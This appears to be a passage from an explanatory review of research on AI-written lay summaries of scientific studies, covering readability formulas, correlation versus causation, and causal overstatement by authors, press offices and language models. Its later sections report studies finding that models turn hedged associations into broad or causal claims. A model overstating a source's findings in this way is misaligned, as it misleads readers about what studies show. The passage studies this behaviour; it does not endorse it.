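# Perceived credibility and causal strength of AI-written science summaries

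## What a lay summary claims and what readers are asked to judge

A lay summary is a short account of a scientific study for readers outside its field. Journals and medical organisations publish these summaries alongside the abstract, a dense paragraph written for other researchers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of them, and several research teams have compared the results with summaries written by people. Some teams asked readers how clear and believable the text was. Others looked for wording that presents a correlation as cause and effect. The two questions are connected because a summary that is easy to read and seems trustworthy could lead readers to accept a causal claim that the study cannot support.

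### Who writes lay summaries, and from what instructions

*Plain language summaries* (Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 90 articles on the genre and defined a plain language summary as a brief text for laypeople that accompanies a scientific publication and covers all of it in a balanced way. The definition excludes news stories and blog posts because they are independent works, not translations of a paper. Plain language summaries are also called lay abstracts, author summaries, digests or significance statements. Their lengths range from 50 words at the *Journal of Applied Sport Psychology* to several hundred at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

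The writers vary too. For *Something for everyone*, Shailes (2017) contacted ten journals and other organisations that together produced about 5,400 summaries a year. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a general science journal, has its authors write a "significance statement" of about 120 words. *PLOS Medicine* paid freelancers for years, then switched to having authors write drafts that editors revise. The journal *eLife* employs writers, who start from the researchers' plain-language answers to a set of questions, and graduate students volunteer as writers for the astronomy site Astrobites. PNAS aims its statements at the journal's own readers, particularly scientists from other fields, rather than the general public, which matters when an experiment uses them to represent human lay writing.

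University press offices write similar summaries for journalists. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and found exaggerated causal claims in a third of the releases. The later study *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* attributes most such exaggeration to the wish to be clear, accessible and striking, but presents this as a belief rather than a finding.

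*ReLay* (2026), a study of AI-written health summaries, cites a survey in which only 5.1% of leading health journals gave written instructions for lay summaries. Cochrane does give detailed instructions. Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, allow 400 to 850 words and ask writers to match their wording to the certainty of the evidence. Writers may say that a treatment "reduces" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they must say that the effect is unclear. For studies that did not assign people to treatment groups at random, the template provides an explanation that differences between the groups could come from differences between the people. Writers may not recommend for or against a treatment. Pitcher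 and colleagues concede that "probably" and "may" mean different things to different readers, and that French has at least three ways of translating "may". Shailes cites a study of 23 months of Cochrane summaries in which none fully followed an earlier set of Cochrane rules.

The main argument for using a language model to write lay summaries is that it saves time. *ReLay* cites figures that medical writers spend more than 165 minutes on an average summary and that drafting with a model cut this time by over 40%. A summary counts as AI-written if a model produced the whole text from an abstract or paper, and as AI-edited if a model revised a person's draft.

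For *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) gave 800 PNAS abstracts one at a time to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with instructions adapted from those that PNAS gives its authors. Each summary had to be no more than 120 words and suit an undergraduate-educated scientist from another specialty. It had to make the paper's implications clear and leave out references and, where possible, numbers and acronyms. The instructions did not require the model to describe the study's design or keep the abstract's hedges, words such as "might" or "suggests" that make a claim less certain. Because the model received only the abstract, it could not report limitations mentioned only in the rest of the paper.

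### Why a survey cannot settle what causes what

Suppose researchers survey 1,200 adults once, asking how often they eat breakfast and how stressed they feel, and find that those who eat breakfast every day report less stress. This common type of study is correlational, because the researchers measure whether two things go together without assigning either to anyone. It is also cross-sectional, because they take all the measurements at a single point in time. Even if the pattern is real, eating breakfast may not reduce stress.

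Confounding is the most familiar reason an association may not be causal. It occurs when a common cause affects both measurements. For example, people with regular working hours may have time for breakfast and also less to worry about. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, describes a confounded association as real but not causal. Analysts can adjust for working hours if they measured them well, but not for causes they didn't measure.

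Causation may also run the other way. Stress can reduce people's appetite or make them leave home without eating, and researchers can't tell from a single questionnaire which came first. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a research guide for kidney transplant doctors, gives a starker example of reverse causation. A survey of current smoking and lung cancer could make cigarettes look protective, because the disease may lead patients to stop smoking.

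Selection, which is less intuitive, can make unrelated things look related. Suppose half of 1,000 adults eat breakfast, and half of each group is stressed, so breakfast and stress are unrelated. A study then recruits only at a wellness clinic that attracts everyone who is stressed and everyone who eats breakfast. The clinic sees all 500 breakfast eaters, 250 of them stressed, and the 250 stressed people who skip breakfast. Among its visitors, the stress rate is 50% for breakfast eaters and 100% for the rest, entirely because of how people entered the sample. *Cross‐Sectional Studies* (Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from early in the coronavirus pandemic, when some studies suggested that smoking protected against infection. The participants came from hospitals, and both smoking-related disease and COVID-19 put people there, which probably accounts for the result.

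Random assignment removes confounding by taking the choice of treatment away from the participants. Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020), in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, explain this with a therapy for depression. Patients who seek treatment may differ from those who do not in age, money or social support, and any of these could account for a better recovery. If chance decides who gets the therapy, these factors no longer influence who is treated, so they are no longer a rival explanation for the result. Similarly, researchers running a breakfast trial would toss a coin for each adult, have one group eat breakfast and the other skip it for some weeks, and then measure stress. It would also be clear that the difference in breakfast habits came before the measured stress.

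Researchers have done this for breakfast and body weight. Bohan Brown, Milanes and colleagues (2021) report in *Eating versus skipping breakfast has no discernible effect on obesity-related anthropometric outcomes* that the evidence consisted mostly of over 90 observational studies before randomised trials accumulated. They pooled the trials, which gave 12 comparisons and 487 participants for body weight. People in the breakfast groups ended up 0.17 kg heavier than people in the skipping groups (95% confidence interval from 0.40 kg lighter to 0.73 kg heavier), which is no discernible effect. The trials were mostly small and none lasted longer than 16 weeks, so they could have missed a slow effect.

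A long trial is sometimes not feasible. Littlecott, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *‘Breakfast: how important is it really?’ A response*, point out that nobody will ever randomly assign children to eat or skip breakfast and then follow them over a long period. They had deliberately avoided strong causal language when they discussed their own breakfast study with the media. Faced with the same difficulty, Grosz and colleagues argue instead that psychologists already draw causal conclusions from non-experimental data and should state their assumptions openly rather than leave them implicit. Correlational data can support a causal claim when there are additional grounds for it, for instance when the supposed cause plainly came first, as a person's genes do, but the breakfast survey has no such grounds.

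### One finding at four strengths

A summary of the breakfast survey could report its finding in any of the following ways. They differ in causal strength, which is how firmly a sentence states that one thing causes another.

| Wording | What it commits the writer to | Does the survey support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating breakfast daily is linked to lower stress." | Daily breakfast and lower stress went together among the people surveyed. | Yes |
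| "Eating breakfast daily may reduce stress." | Breakfast might have an effect on stress. | Only as a hypothesis |
| "Eating breakfast daily reduces stress." | If people took up daily breakfast, their stress would fall, and this holds for people in general. | No |
| "Eat breakfast to cut stress." | Breakfast reduces stress, it would do so for the reader, and the benefit is worth the trouble. | No |

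"Linked to" is associational and means only that two things occur together. "Reduces" makes the sentence a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached. The sentence therefore leaves out the 1,200 respondents and the uncertainty.

"May reduce" is hard to classify because "reduce" is causal and "may" only lowers the writer's confidence in the claim. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary papers, lists "linked to" as non-causal and "reduces" as causal, and treats "may" as a qualifier. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) starts from a four-level scale (causal, conditional causal, correlational, none) and puts "may" sentences in the conditional class. It then merges that class with the correlational one because general readers often have difficulty telling them apart. In a Cochrane summary, "may reduce" also reports a formal grading of the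 evidence, but it reports no such grading when a language model writes it from an abstract alone.

Causal strengthening occurs when a summary states a causal claim more firmly than its source text does. Causal overstatement occurs when a text states one more firmly than the study's design can support, regardless of how the source words it.

If the breakfast researchers wrote "linked to" in their abstract and the summary uses "reduces", the summary both strengthens their claim and overstates the evidence. If the researchers wrote "reduces" themselves and a model copied the verb, the summary overstates the evidence just as badly but doesn't strengthen the claim. If the study was instead a large, well-run trial and the researchers cautiously wrote "may reduce", a summary with "reduces" would strengthen the claim without necessarily overstating the evidence. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments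 between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compares diabetes guidelines with the research they cite. It defines a "causal language jump" as a statement causally stronger than its source, and such a jump likewise does not have to be a mistake.

Checking a summary against its abstract therefore catches claims that the summary strengthened but misses overstatement already in the abstract, which is common. Calvin Isch and colleagues found causal language in the titles or abstracts of an average of 46% of cross-sectional social science articles between 1980 and 2024, according to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). The team's web page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, illustrates overstatement with two made-up sentences. In the careful version, those among 80 undergraduates who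 used social media more reported slightly higher anxiety. In the overstated one, social media use causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental disorders among the young. Besides changing the verb, the overstated version omits the sample and the word "slightly".

### What experiments ask readers

Readers can approve of a summary in several senses, and a study that measures one of them may reveal little about the others.

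| Outcome | A question that would measure it for the breakfast summary |
|---|---|
| Clarity | How clear was the writing? |
| Felt understanding | How much of it did you understand? |
| Tested comprehension | What did the researchers measure, and what did they find? |
| Credibility of the author | How credible is the scientist who wrote this? |
| Credibility of the claim | How believable is the finding as the summary states it? |
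| Judgement of causal evidence | Does this study give evidence that breakfast reduces stress? |
| Belief in the causal claim | Does eating breakfast reduce stress? |

Markowitz measured the first four. Participants rated on seven-point scales how clear the writing was, how much of it they understood and how credible "the scientist who wrote this summary" was. No scientist wrote the GPT-4 summaries, so for those, participants were rating an author they imagined. In the first of the two reader experiments, participants were also told to base their judgements on how the summary was written, which makes the credibility question similar to a question about style. Markowitz did not ask about the credibility of the findings, because earlier work suggested that people rate scientists and their science much alike. That may be true of general impressions, but it is less obvious for a specific causal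 claim, since a reader can think well of a scientist and still doubt that breakfast affects stress.

Measuring comprehension, meaning what readers can correctly answer or restate about a study, requires a test. In the second experiment, Markowitz gave readers one multiple-choice question per text and asked them to summarise the study in their own words. Google's Gemini wrote the questions and two other models checked them, while two OpenAI models graded the summaries for accuracy. Stoll and colleagues also distinguish felt understanding from knowledge. Their examples include a rating of whether readers "understand this research more" after reading, and a quiz item on whether the research concerned HIV, FIV (a virus of cats) or influenza. A reader could do well on both and still get the causal question wrong. Someone who answers that the survey found less stress among breakfast eaters has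 understood the result, but may not have noticed that participants weren't assigned to eat or skip breakfast.

The last two outcomes in the table can also differ for the same reader. A lifelong breakfast eater may be sure that breakfast calms people and still see that this survey does not show it, while a sceptic may accept the survey as causal evidence and remain unpersuaded. Isch and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,105 participants on whether readers think abstracts provide causal evidence, which is a judgement about a study. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* is about belief itself, and whether readers draw a causal conclusion when a writer only explains why a correlation might exist.

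Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. According to the research that Markowitz draws on, people tend to use this feeling when they take in information, and so tend to prefer simple text. Whether ease also makes causal claims more convincing is a separate question.

The effects of style and causal wording on readers are hard to separate because both often change in the same edit. For example, a model might rewrite an abstract's sentence "habitual breakfast consumption was inversely associated with perceived stress" as "eating breakfast every day reduces stress". The new sentence has shorter words and a causal verb, and either change could make readers more inclined to believe that breakfast lowers stress. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a third version, "people who ate breakfast every day felt less stressed", which is just as plain but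 makes no causal claim.

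## How AI-written summaries differ in style from human ones

Most comparisons of AI-written and human summaries assess simplicity with software that measures features such as word and sentence length. AI-written summaries score as simpler on most of these measures, but how much simpler depends heavily on what the researchers asked the model to do.

### How a formula scores a text

The best-known measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which the writing expert Rudolf Flesch devised in the 1940s. It needs only two averages:

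Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Ohio State University's *Flesch Reading Ease Score* labels scores of 0 to 29 "very difficult", 30 to 49 "difficult", 60 to 69 "standard" and 90 to 100 "very easy". Here are two invented reports of the breakfast survey, each 20 words long and equally cautious about cause and effect.

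| Passage | Sentences | Syllables | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Habitual breakfast consumption was associated with lower stress in this survey of adults, but a single survey cannot establish causation." | 1 | 40 | 206.835 − 1.015 × 20 − 84.6 × 2.00 | 17.3 |
| "Adults who ate breakfast each day reported less stress. But a single survey cannot show that breakfast was the reason." | 2 | 29 | 206.835 − 1.015 × 10 − 84.6 × 1.45 | 74.0 |

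Shorter words account for about 47 of the 57 points between the two passages, and splitting the sentence accounts for the other 10. A related formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, converts the same two averages into a US school grade. It puts the first passage at grade 15.8, near the end of a university degree, and the second at grade 5.4.

Flesch (1979), in *How to Write Plain English*, admitted that using a "mechanical gadget" to judge writing looks unintelligent at first, but insisted that his readability formula works because it reflects how the mind takes in a page. The formula does not measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the score unchanged.

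### GPT-4 against the authors of PNAS papers

Markowitz combined the Flesch score with two measures from a word-counting program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The first is the percentage of a text's words that appear in the program's dictionary of everyday English, which assumes that a word like "job" is easier than "occupation". The second is a score for analytic style, which rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, adverbs, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and negations, so formal prose scores higher than storytelling.

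Because the three measures use different scales, Markowitz standardised each one, expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average text. The index is then:

Simplicity = common words + Flesch Reading Ease − analytic style

A text scores 1 if it is one standard deviation above average in common words and average on the other two measures. If it is also one standard deviation more formal than average, it scores 0.

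Study 1a applied the index to 34,584 PNAS papers that had both an abstract and a significance statement by the authors. Study 1b compared the authors' statements with GPT-4's for 800 of these papers.

| Average | Abstracts (34,584) | Authors' statements (34,584) | Authors' statements (800) | GPT-4's statements (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 67.79% | 69.77% | 69.84% | 75.53% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 12.49 | 12.96 | 12.86 | 17.59 |
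| Analytic style | 94.31 | 92.34 | 92.32 | 92.73 |

The authors' statements were only slightly simpler than their abstracts. The gap on the index was d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and the gap on the Flesch score alone was close to zero (d = 0.04). GPT-4's statements were simpler than the authors' statements by d = 0.58. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly picked GPT-4 statement would be simpler than a randomly picked author's statement about 66% of the time.

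GPT-4's summaries were simpler than the human ones mainly because they used more common words (d = 0.87). They also had higher Flesch readability scores, though this difference was smaller (d = 0.37). Analytic style did not differ reliably, but after Markowitz adjusted for the papers' topics, GPT-4's prose was more formal than the human prose.

Even the simpler summaries are hard to read. Average Flesch scores of 12.86 and 17.59 both fall in the hardest band, and the second nearly matches the score of the dense breakfast passage above. With sentence length unchanged, a gain of 4.7 points amounts to about seven fewer syllables in a 120-word summary. The prompt helps explain the small gain, because it described a reader trained in another science and didn't mention short words or the general public. For the first reader experiment, Markowitz chose the five pairs that differed most in their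 use of common words, so participants saw a sharper contrast than these averages suggest.

This early result came from one journal and one model, which newer models have long since replaced. Most later comparisons come from medicine, and in most of them the model was asked for plainer prose.

### The prompt makes much of the difference

Rinderknecht, Engelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, studied 204 papers from *Cancers*, a journal that requires a lay summary with every article. ChatGPT-4 wrote two summaries of each paper from its title, abstract and keywords. The first prompt followed the journal's guidelines, and the second added a request for a sixth-grade reading level and the highest possible Flesch score. The median Flesch score was 20 for the author-written summaries, 36 for the first prompt and 47 for the second.

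The second prompt named the readability formula the researchers would use, so part of that gain came from optimizing for it. Even so, the resulting summaries had a median reading level of grade 12, six grades above the target. Median sentence length fell only slightly, from 22 words to 20, but average word length fell from 1.9 syllables to 1.6, which alone raises the Flesch score by about 25 points.

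Analytic style also changes when the prompt is more demanding. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite the abstracts of 275 Cochrane cancer reviews at a sixth-grade level on the SMOG index, which uses the number of long words in a text to estimate the years of schooling needed to understand it. The median SMOG score fell from 13.1 for Cochrane's own plain language summaries to 8.2 for ChatGPT's. Analytic style, which had not changed in the PNAS summaries, fell from 95.5 to 55.9. When the team then asked for a more emotional version, both measures rose most of the way back, to 11.4 and 85.7.

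AI summaries can lose their readability advantage when the prompt doesn't ask for plain language. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had ten models summarise prostate cancer papers both for scientists and in plain language. The scientific summaries were about as hard to read as the abstracts, with median Flesch scores of 24.1 and 25.5, while the plain ones scored 42.3. Human-written plain summaries scored 28.8, but they covered different papers from other journals, so differences in subject may explain part of the gap. The team included staff of the drug company Pfizer and the research-software firm Digital Science.

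Lyu and Ke (2025) provide a clear counterexample in *Not too long do read*. They collected over 35,000 notes, each about 25 words long, in which researchers describe papers for the readers of review articles. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, summarised the same papers' abstracts after seeing five of the researchers' notes as examples. The models' summaries were harder to read than the researchers' notes on all seven readability formulas. They were also harder than the abstracts, except that Llama 4's were slightly easier on one formula. The researchers' notes averaged grade 15.3 and the abstracts grade 16.2, while the models' averages ranged from 18.1 to 23.8. The models, which had not been asked to write for laypeople, used longer sentences and reused more of the abstracts' vocabulary than the researchers did.

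The most recent comparison of commercial models is *Improving readability of layperson abstracts and summaries in oncology* (Pannu, Cano and colleagues, 2026), which has no human baseline. The researchers gave 25 cancer abstracts to GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Each model wrote three versions per prompt, and the researchers kept the easiest to read. Flesch scores ranged from 38.0 to 61.6 depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed for medical abstracts produced texts at grade levels 9.6 to 11.4, while a casual request produced texts at 11.8 to 13.4. Pub2Post, a tool built for lay summaries, had a Flesch score of 82.3, but its summaries were about 390 words long, compared with 81 to 156 for the general models. These scores are well above GPT-4's at PNAS, though it is unclear how much of the rise is due to better models and how much to different prompts and papers.

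### Whether the easier text is still accurate

Two of Rinderknecht's co-authors, both experienced clinical researchers, rated every summary for factual accuracy on a five-point scale without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it. One gave the top mark to 71% of the human summaries and to 81% or 82% of the AI-written ones, depending on the prompt. The other gave it to 62% of the human summaries and to 79% and 82% of the AI-written ones. Twelve percent of the human summaries received a score below 4 from at least one rater, compared with 2% and 1% of the summaries in the two AI-written sets.

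Mondal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Model Chatbots*, found that most chatbots wrote summaries that were easier to read than human ones, but less accurate. They took 30 human summaries from before the release of ChatGPT and asked six chatbots to summarise the same abstracts for sixth to eighth graders. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the human summaries averaged 22.6 and the chatbots' between 37.7 (Copilot) and 68.8 (Gemini). Only Copilot's gain was too uneven to be reliable. Three of the researchers then marked the unlabelled summaries out of ten. The human summaries averaged 9.40 for accuracy, and every chatbot scored reliably lower, between 8.22 and 9.13. Gemini's summaries were the easiest to read and the least accurate. They were also the shortest, at 95 words against 147 for the human ones, and got the lowest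 marks for reporting the main findings, so they were probably easier partly because they left things out.

Length may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Summaries lost marks for missing information on Rinderknecht's scale, and the human summaries in that study were shorter, with a median of 117 words against 139 for the AI ones. Length can't explain all of the disagreement, because Copilot's texts in Mondal's study were as long as the human ones and still lost marks.

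A bigger problem is that Rinderknecht's raters checked each summary against the abstract and keywords, which were almost exactly what the model was given. The human authors knew the whole paper, so a rater could count any detail they added from outside the abstract as a departure from the source. Stenzl and colleagues had the same problem with an automated check. A panel of five models classed 40.6% of the statements in human plain summaries as unsupported by the title and abstract, against 9.6% in AI-written scientific summaries. Stenzl and colleagues suspect that many of the human "hallucinations" were background added to help lay readers.

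In practice, a person may edit what the model drafts. McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, in which ten medical writers wrote some summaries from scratch and revised AI drafts of others. Blinded experts rated accuracy at 3.5 out of 5 for the summaries written from scratch, 4.0 for those based on ChatGPT drafts and 3.9 for those based on drafts from a purpose-built system. In a separate comparison of 48 published summaries, the medical writers' texts had an average reading level of about grade 12, and the purpose-built system's about grade 9. These figures are labelled Flesch Reading Ease scores in the paper, but they only make sense as school grades. All nine authors worked for the AI company Sorcero, the drug maker UCB or the communications firm Lumanity, which have a commercial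 interest in faster summaries.

### What the counts miss

Readability formulas are a poor guide to what readers find readable. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight of them with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch score had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, so it accounts for about 8% of their variation. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the measure researchers in this field use most, had a correlation of 0.16. Readers rated one summary about acute respiratory distress syndrome 4.05 out of 5, although most formulas put it at college level or above. The formulas penalised the long name of the disease but did not account for the explanation that it is "a very serious lung disease".

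In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons people gave when judging how advanced 90 GPT-4 explanations were. People mentioned wording most often, but also examples, analogies, the amount of detail and the topic itself, none of which a syllable count can measure.

Readability formulas also miss the meaning lost when a simpler word replaces a technical one. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers with a scientific or technical background found a model's simplified version easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgements, but it cautions that replacing a term such as "latent variables" with a generic paraphrase loses precision. McMinn and colleagues noticed models adding small words that change the emphasis, as when "3 months" of survival in one group became "only 3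 months". The added "only" hardly changes a readability score, but it implies that the difference matters.

Hedges are the most important case for causal claims. The next table scores four ways of reporting the breakfast survey.

| Sentence | Claim | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating breakfast each day may be associated with less stress." | Hedged association | 61.3 |
| "Eating breakfast each day cuts stress." | Cause, no hedge | 87.9 |
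| "Eating breakfast each day may cut stress." | Cause, hedged | 91.0 |
| "People who ate breakfast each day felt less stress." | Association | 94.3 |

A model that rewrites the first sentence as the second gains 27 points by dropping the hedge and turning an association into an effect. The formula doesn't require either change. "May" has one syllable and slightly raises the score, and the plain associational sentence scores as the easiest of the four. An editor therefore can't tell from a higher score whether the model simplified the wording or changed the claim. Markowitz's index can't show this either, although its analytic component favours some cautious wording because it treats auxiliary verbs such as "may" and negations such as "not" as signs of less formal text.

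Šuto Pavičić and colleagues classified each abstract and its ChatGPT version as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear about whether the treatment worked and was safe, and found that simplification did not change the categories. However, moderate- and high-quality evidence both count as conclusive, so a summary could change "probably reduces" to "reduces" and stay in the same category. LIWC's score for confident, authoritative language rose from 50.0 for the abstracts to 67.2 for the ChatGPT versions. That suggests a more assured tone, but the score doesn't show whether any particular claim about a treatment became stronger.

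## How strongly human and AI-written summaries state causal claims

Researchers have to classify the claims in summaries, by hand or with software, to find out whether they present correlations as causal effects. They have done this for journal abstracts, press releases, news stories and, since 2024, text written by language models. The human-written texts are relevant because models summarise them and because the alternative to using a model is a human writer.

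### Journal authors already overstate

In the largest count, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Isch and colleagues found that an average of 46% of cross-sectional articles used causal language about their own results. According to the news site Silicon Canals, they searched five databases for keywords that signal cross-sectional methods and removed any study with a longitudinal or quasi-experimental part, because such designs can sometimes support a causal claim. That left 194,631 social science articles. The share using causal language stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and had passed 60% by 2024, so the average is as high as 46% only because most of the articles are recent.

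GPT-4o produced the original labels, and the team checked them against those of expert coders. The team then trained BERT, a smaller language model, on GPT-4o's labels and used it to classify the whole collection. When GPT-4o labelled a text causal, the experts usually agreed, but it missed some that they considered causal, so 46% is probably a slight underestimate. However, the figure may overstate how often causal wording was unjustified. Two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had designs that justified causal wording.

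Causal language is common even in highly ranked journals. Among the 127,598 articles matched to a journal ranking, 54.4% of those in higher-ranked journals used it, compared with 43.3% in lower-ranked journals and 43.2% in a set of 20 elite journals. In 2024 the rate ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research. The *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* does not allow causal claims, but 12.9% of its articles contained them.

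Abstracts can also be more cautious than the full papers. The researchers checked the full text of 25 papers with purely descriptive abstracts and found a matching causal claim in 11. Another 25 papers had an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract, and all of them repeated it in the text. A model that reads the whole paper may therefore find limitations that the abstract omits, but also extra causal claims.

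Health research has a similar problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on causal inference, collects several earlier counts. One team used software to classify about 38,000 observational studies in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found direct causal language in about 32%, usually only in the conclusions. Another team asked expert reviewers to judge the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. The reviewers considered the wording too strong for the evidence in 34% of the academic papers and 48% of the media articles. Their judgments come closer to measuring causal overstatement than a count of causal verbs does, because they compared each claim with the strength of the study.

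Factors other than the strength of the evidence also influence an author's choice of verb. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, found causal language more often in work by less experienced authors and smaller teams, though this finding is correlational.

### Press officers and freelance writers

Press releases resemble lay summaries more than abstracts do. Sumner and colleagues used a seven-level scale to rate the main claims in British university press releases and the papers they described. The five levels that assert a link are, from weakest to strongest, "is associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". A release counted as exaggerated if its main claim was causally stronger on this scale than any in the paper's abstract or discussion. By this standard, 60 of the 182 releases about correlational research exaggerated.

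Such figures depend heavily on how finely a scale divides cautious wordings. Sumner and colleagues counted a step from "associated with" to "might increase" as exaggeration, but later research found that readers do not consistently rank either as stronger. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that a reanalysis of the same releases, which treated the cautious wordings alike, put the rate at 19% instead of 33%. It also found that the rate fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after Sumner's paper had drawn press officers' attention to the problem, though it acknowledges that the drop may have had other causes. A gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between rates for human and AI summaries from different studies could come from the scoring rules alone.

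Exaggerated claims tend to spread from press releases to the news. Sumner and colleagues found that 81% of news stories exaggerated the causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Exaggeration brought little or no extra coverage. Of the exaggerated releases, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

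Sumner's study could only observe what press offices wrote. *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) tested experimentally how paying writers to attract attention affects their summaries. The experiment assigned each of 149 freelance writers one of three ways to earn a $5 bonus: having a reader answer questions about the research correctly, click to learn more, or expect the summary to be among the most shared. The freelancers wrote 595 summaries of health and climate papers, each with a headline and about three sentences. Coders divided the summaries into single pieces of information and compared each piece with the abstract and press release the writer had received.

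Writers with the accuracy bonus produced about 4.3 accurate pieces of information per summary. The click bonus reduced this by 0.61 and the sharing bonus by 0.82. Inaccurate pieces, which included causal statements about correlational findings, stayed rare at 0.35 to 0.39 per summary. The coders also counted incomplete information as inaccurate, so a small rise in causal errors could have gone unnoticed. Writers with the click or sharing bonus replaced details of the research with new material that made it seem relevant to the reader. The share of summaries that mentioned who or what the researchers had studied fell from 48% with the accuracy bonus to 39% with the click bonus and 34% with the sharing bonus. Summaries written for clicks or shares were also easier to read, by 7 to 10 points on the Flesch scale.

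Leaving out details can still mislead readers. With the accuracy bonus, 29% of summaries drew a practical conclusion that the source did not support, such as advice to change one's diet based on a correlation. The sharing bonus raised this by 12 percentage points, though the increase was only marginally significant. In a separate experiment, readers of the click-seeking summaries were more likely to think that doctors officially recommended the behaviours studied, although doctors did not officially recommend four of the five.

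Serra-Garcia gave the same task to GPT-3.5, already an old model by the time the paper appeared. With the accuracy goal, its summaries contained an average of 5.4 pieces of information, of which 5.2 were accurate. An average of 0.1 pieces came from outside the materials, compared with 0.8 for the freelancers. When the prompt asked for clicks or shares, GPT-3.5 also included fewer accurate pieces of information, but the drop was smaller than for the freelancers. AI summaries can therefore be more careful than human ones, and the comparison depends on which humans wrote the summaries and what they were paid to achieve.

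### Models make claims broader

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical papers. Two experts marked a text as generalised if it reported results with a generic statement, in the present tense, or as a recommendation to act. A third coder, who did not know the source of each text, largely agreed with them on a sample of 100.

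Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. The models differed greatly in their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of those abstracts had a generalised conclusion.

| Share of summaries with a generalised conclusion | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
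| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the tests, it nearly doubled the odds compared with the simple request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies" was too vague, because it did not specify that leaving out the sample or changing the tense would count as one.

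The study also compared the models with medical experts, who had already summarised the same 100 full papers for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ reliably from the papers in how often they generalised. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the experts. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, that ratio would correspond to about 55% of the AI-written ones, which is less than three times as many. Claude, whose summaries of abstracts had stayed closest to the originals, was not part of this comparison. Press officers or freelancers might also have generalised more often than the experts.

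A broad claim is not necessarily a causal one, and a causal claim can be narrow. Four ways of summarising the breakfast survey illustrate the difference:

| Summary | Generalised? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|
| "Among 1,200 adults surveyed, those who ate breakfast daily reported less stress." | No | No |
| "Eating breakfast daily is linked to lower stress." | Yes | No |
| "Eating breakfast daily lowered stress among the 1,200 adults surveyed." | No | Yes |
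| "Eating breakfast daily lowers stress." | Yes | Yes |

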